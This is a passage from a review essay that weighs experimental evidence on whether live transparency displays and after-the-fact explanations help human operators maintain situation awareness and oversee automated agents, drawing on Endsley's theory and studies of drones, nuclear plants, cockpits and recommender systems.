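Okamura and Yamada's results have other possible explanations. They inferred trust from people's choices, so strictly they observed reliance. Participants also had a reason to rely on the drone regardless of trust, because automatic inspection was faster and they had a time limit. The researchers estimated that inspecting all 22 required checkpoints by hand would have taken 550 seconds, and the limit was 510. Time pressure can't fully explain their choices, since people who saw the message switched to manual inspection anyway. But they may have obeyed it without learning anything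 about when the drone was reliable. The message also depended on the software having information that the person would do better than the drone, which the researchers had arranged in advance.

### The distinction in policy

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Endsley's professional society, distinguishes explanation from transparency in its policy submission, *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* (2025). The submission makes separate recommendations on each for safety-critical uses such as driving and healthcare. It cites both of Endsley's 2023 articles and names no individual author.

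Recommendation 5 is that AI systems must be able to explain their actions or outputs in a form users can understand. Recommendation 6 is that they must be transparent during use, showing, among other things, their confidence and their ability to handle current and upcoming situations. The society asks for both so that people can calibrate their trust in real time. An operator with only the explanation could know that the AI performs poorly in rain but not that the current case involves rain.

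Recommendation 6 may be hard to comply with until developers build systems that can recognise their own limits. The two recommendations also cover what information people should receive, but not whether their trust is calibrated as a result. Recommendation 7 comes closer to testing that, because it would require developers to demonstrate, with representative users in realistic conditions, that operators can detect the AI's deficiencies and take over in time. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society also wants developers to be liable for how their systems perform, because users often cannot tell when a system is failing.

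On 29 September 2026, Endsley was due to speak at the National Academies' *Trust and Transparency in Human-AI Teams* webinar with Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and Q. Vera Liao of the University of Michigan. The announcement lists topics, including when AI systems should defer to human judgment, but does not give the speakers' positions.

An AI system that recognised rain could defer those cases to the operator, and together they could reach 92% accuracy without her having to judge the weather. In *Ironies*, Endsley wants AI systems to ask for help in this way, but adds that any transfer of control must allow people time to rebuild their SA. The 92% depends on the operator still being right 80% of the time when a case suddenly arrives. If she has been out of the loop and is right only 60% of the time, the handover does not improve accuracy.

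## What experiments show about transparency and explanations

If Endsley is right, a display that shows what an AI system is doing and will do next should improve operators' awareness, their performance and their choices about when to rely on the system, without overloading them. Explanations should help mainly with later decisions, by improving operators' mental models. The evidence mostly supports the predicted benefits of such displays but is mixed on overload. Hardly any of it tests the prediction about explanations.

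### Choosing between an agent's plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Its recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as new intelligence or the commander's intent. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. The lowest gave basic information about the plans, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the highest added its uncertainty.

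According to the National Academies, adding the agent's reasoning to the display raised correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection of its bad advice by 12%. Adding uncertainty raised them by a further 2% and 14%. If the display had only made people trust the agent more, correct use would have risen but correct rejection would have fallen, because people would have accepted more bad plans too. Workload and response times did not increase.

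The reasoning helped participants with the decision they were making, so reasons can help with current decisions as well as later ones. But Mercado and colleagues measured performance, trust, workload and usability, not SA, so their results can't show that better SA caused the improvement.

The benefit of showing uncertainty also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If the 14% is in percentage points, participants would reject about five more bad plans per 100 missions at the experiment's error rate. If the agent were wrong only 5% of the time, they would reject less than one more, even if they stayed just as alert.

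In two experiments reported in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), 208 and 163 people decided whether to close a school because of expected snow. They used an automated forecast that was 70% or 90% reliable, with or without the raw data behind it. The raw data tended to help most when the forecast was less reliable. Short also cites a 2024 study by Gegoff and colleagues in which greater transparency made people more accurate with a system that was 65% reliable but not with one that was 90% reliable. Two other studies she cites did not find that the effect of transparency depended on reliability.

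If the pattern holds, it complicates Endsley's position. She argues in her automation conundrum that people oversee a system worst when it is very reliable, and these results suggest that transparency also helps them least then.

### What the reviews found

Endsley has described two reviews of this research as "extensive meta-analyses", meaning studies that combine the statistics from many experiments. This description is inaccurate for the first, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022). They call it a systematic literature review and say that the experiments reported their statistics too differently for a rigorous quantitative comparison. The National Academies say that the second, by Wickens and colleagues, reviewed 15 studies and found significant support for using transparency to counter out-of-the-loop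 problems.

Van de Merwe and colleagues selected 17 studies from 1,714 search results. Nine of the 17 measured situation awareness, and each found either an improvement or no effect. Counting results this way gives a study of 10 people the same weight as one of 176, and a small study can easily miss a real benefit. Still, if transparency had no effect on awareness, chance should make it appear harmful about as often as helpful. The absence of studies showing harm is therefore some evidence of a real benefit, unless researchers left such studies unpublished.

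The findings varied with the participants' task. In six studies, people accepted or rejected an agent's proposals. Transparency generally helped them choose correctly and did not add to their workload, but only one of these studies measured SA, and its results conflicted. In five others, people supervised a system and stepped in when necessary, and transparency tended to improve their awareness and performance. In the remaining six, people only watched, and there was no clear pattern. This last group included both of the review's studies of self-driving vehicles, so the review has no evidence about people having to take over from a self-driving vehicle, the example Endsley uses most often.

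The most realistic studies of supervision took place in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operators. In the first two, additions to the interface included showing automatic activity next to the components concerned. Operators responded faster to problems, noticed more deviations and reported less workload. In the third, an agent ran much of the plant and separate screens showed what it was doing. These screens did not improve SA, and operators detected fewer deviations and checked less information.

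Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not follow both the plant and the agent, and that the extra screens drew their attention away. The agent also had a much larger role than the automation in the earlier experiments, so the location of the information may not fully explain the result.

Researchers have since carried out meta-analyses, with conflicting results. Short reports the effect sizes from one by Sargent and colleagues (2023). By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

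| Effect of more transparency on | Routine operation | When the automation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −1.02 | −0.44 |

People made fewer errors whether the automation worked or failed, but the improvement was less than half as large when it failed, which is when an overseer matters most. People also depended more on the automation during failures, which is worrying because they should normally depend less on a system that has just failed. This increase is hard to reconcile with the fall in errors, unless much of the extra dependence was on parts of the system that still worked.

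In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) found 46 eligible experiments. They differed so much in what they disclosed and what participants had to do that she grouped them by type of comparison before combining any. From a meta-analysis of ten comparable studies, she could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. She sees little evidence that designers can apply transparency as a general principle.

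An inconclusive average from ten studies does not show that transparency has no effect. Rajabiyazdi also had not yet combined the results on situation awareness or workload, or checked for publication bias. But her objection also applies to the more favourable reviews. An average across battery indicators, flight paths and written reasons is little help in predicting what a particular new display will do.

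### When the display costs too much attention

The clearest evidence against Endsley comes from a US Army study, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025). In it, 24 Army aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, tracking a target and managing fuel. When software estimated that a pilot had too much or too little to do, it could automate a task or hand one back. Each pilot used both a transparent display, which showed the automation's state and reasons, and an opaque one, which showed much less.

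Citing Endsley's theory, the researchers had predicted that the transparent display would reduce workload and improve SA. Instead, workload rose with the transparent display, and the pilots understood and projected the situation better with the opaque one. Pilots also kept a better understanding of the situation when the software only suggested taking over a task and left the decision to them than when it took over by itself. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with more information available at certain phases or on request.

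This result supports Christopher Miller's objection that busy military operators have no attention to spare for live transparency. Endsley could reply that the display was badly designed, since her principles call for clear presentation, not as much information as possible. That may be true, and the simulation was simple and had only 24 participants. But if every unfavourable result counts as a design failure, no experiment could count against transparency. To make a testable prediction, she would have to say beforehand which displays should work.

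Overload also depends on the person. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) describes an experiment in which more transparency helped people who scored high on a measure of attention use automation more accurately, but had no effect on people with lower scores. A display could therefore improve average results in a test without helping many of its users.

More detail does not always help either. In a review for the Australian defence department, DST Group found that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a robot that told its supervisor it saw an obstacle on one side and was turning the other way. Adding that the turn was to avoid a collision did not improve SA. Most people would have guessed the purpose anyway, so the longer message told them almost nothing new.

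### Seeing the evidence before the recommendation

Another approach is to show people the information behind a recommendation and let them form their own view first. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh tested this in two online experiments with 90 people each (*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, 2023). Participants decided whether a probe should attempt to land on Mars. Some went straight to six charts about the planned trajectory. Others first saw information about satellites, dust storms and the entry angle, and some of them also had to answer questions about it. Everyone made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision.

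In the first experiment, the AI was always right. Participants who had seen the background information agreed with it 80–95% of the time before they knew its recommendation, compared with 60–85% for those who had not. In the second, the AI was right only 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions. Background information made people significantly less likely to accept its wrong recommendations, but those with the most information still accepted roughly 40% of them. They also reported more effort and mental demand.

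Srivastava and colleagues treat initial agreement with the AI as a "crude measure" of shared SA, because two people tossing coins over a yes-or-no decision would agree half the time, and agreeing with an AI that is wrong is not good awareness. The final decisions are better evidence, since they show that people resisted bad advice. However, the researchers had chosen errors that beginners could detect, and they set no time limit. The driver in the earlier example has only six seconds, which is too short to study the evidence and then wait for a recommendation.

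The researchers also asked some participants to rate each trajectory chart as good, bad or uncertain, to make them think about it. With the fully reliable AI, these participants had lower initial agreement, less trust in the AI and a higher workload. But the differences in agreement and trust were not statistically significant, so they do not establish that the exercise harmed awareness. With the unreliable AI, the trend was reversed but also not significant.

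### Explanations and mental models

Endsley assumes that a fuller explanation takes more effort to absorb. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, tested a mathematical version of this idea. They explained an agent's reward function, the formula that defines what it is trying to achieve, by grouping similar situations together. To choose the groups, they maximised

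*I*(*Y*;*Z*) − *β* × *I*(*X*;*Z*)

Here *X* is the full set of features that the agent considers, *Y* is the reward it assigns and *Z* is the simplified explanation. The first term measures how much the explanation reveals about the reward, and the second measures how complicated the explanation is. *β* sets the penalty for complexity. For a delivery robot, the explanation might distinguish twelve types of terrain when *β* is low, but only "good" and "bad" terrain when it is high.

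In both test tasks used by Sanneman and colleagues, the complexity of an explanation correlated with workload, and its accuracy correlated with how well people understood which features mattered to the agent. Accuracy also correlated with a measure of understanding based on the agent's behaviour, but only in one task. Sanneman and colleagues think the more complicated graphics in the other task may be responsible. Whatever the cause, people can learn which features matter to a system without being able to predict what it will do, which supports Endsley's view that operators need direct help with projection.

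The formula also suggests that Endsley's two categories lie on a single scale. A designer could use a high *β* to give a driver a short explanation on the motorway and a low *β* to give the same driver a long version of it at home that evening.

Paleja and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, found that explanations could improve SA but did not help everyone's performance. Novices benefited, although the explanations took mental effort to process. Experts performed worse with explanations, apparently because they learned too little from them to justify the attention they required. This fits Endsley's account if the experts already had good mental models, but it means she can't assume explanations are harmless to people who don't need them.

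In an experiment with 24 chemical engineering students, Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that showing a machine-learning system's rationale improved reliance, trust, performance or workload. The students judged whether hydraulic parts needed replacing, with advice from a system that showed its decision rules, the weight it gave to each feature, or both. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested whether explanations helped with the decision at hand, whereas Endsley expects them to improve later decisions.

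In Verhagen's simulations of morally sensitive work, people accepted more moral responsibility when an agent explained the possible consequences of a decision. He also found that the effects of transparency and explanations depend on how much the person and the agent need each other to do the task. Results from people who only approve an agent's plans may therefore not apply to people who work alongside it.

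### Why the division of labour remains untested

Several features of this research make it hard to apply to real oversight. Twelve of the 17 studies in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues used non-experts, often university students. Some researchers measured awareness with SAGAT, Endsley's technique of asking people factual questions about the situation during a task, while others used SART, in which people rate their own awareness. In one helicopter study that used both, transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART scores. SART may partly measure confidence, and people are poor judges of their own situation awareness.

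The AI in these experiments was also often scripted. Srivastava and colleagues, for instance, fixed all of the AI's responses in advance. Researchers can make sure that any reasons a scripted system shows are the real ones, but a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its output. None of these experiments tested whether transparency or explanations help people oversee an agent built on a language model.

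In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teaming from 2015 to 2025. They conclude that teams work best when, among other things, transparency helps people calibrate their reliance on AI without burdening them. They did not formally assess the studies' quality, and they call for research that follows teams over time in real settings.

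Testing the roles Endsley gives to transparency and explanations requires this kind of research, because she expects explanations to help later. In a direct test, researchers could randomly assign drivers in a simulator to receive a live display, an explanation after each trip, both or neither. They would pause the simulator at intervals and ask what the car was about to do. After several weeks, they would remove the display and the explanations and ask the drivers to predict how the car would behave on unfamiliar roads. If Endsley is right, the display should matter most for the first set of answers and the explanations for the second. If drivers who had only the display did as well on the unfamiliar roads as those who also received explanations, the explanations would add little.
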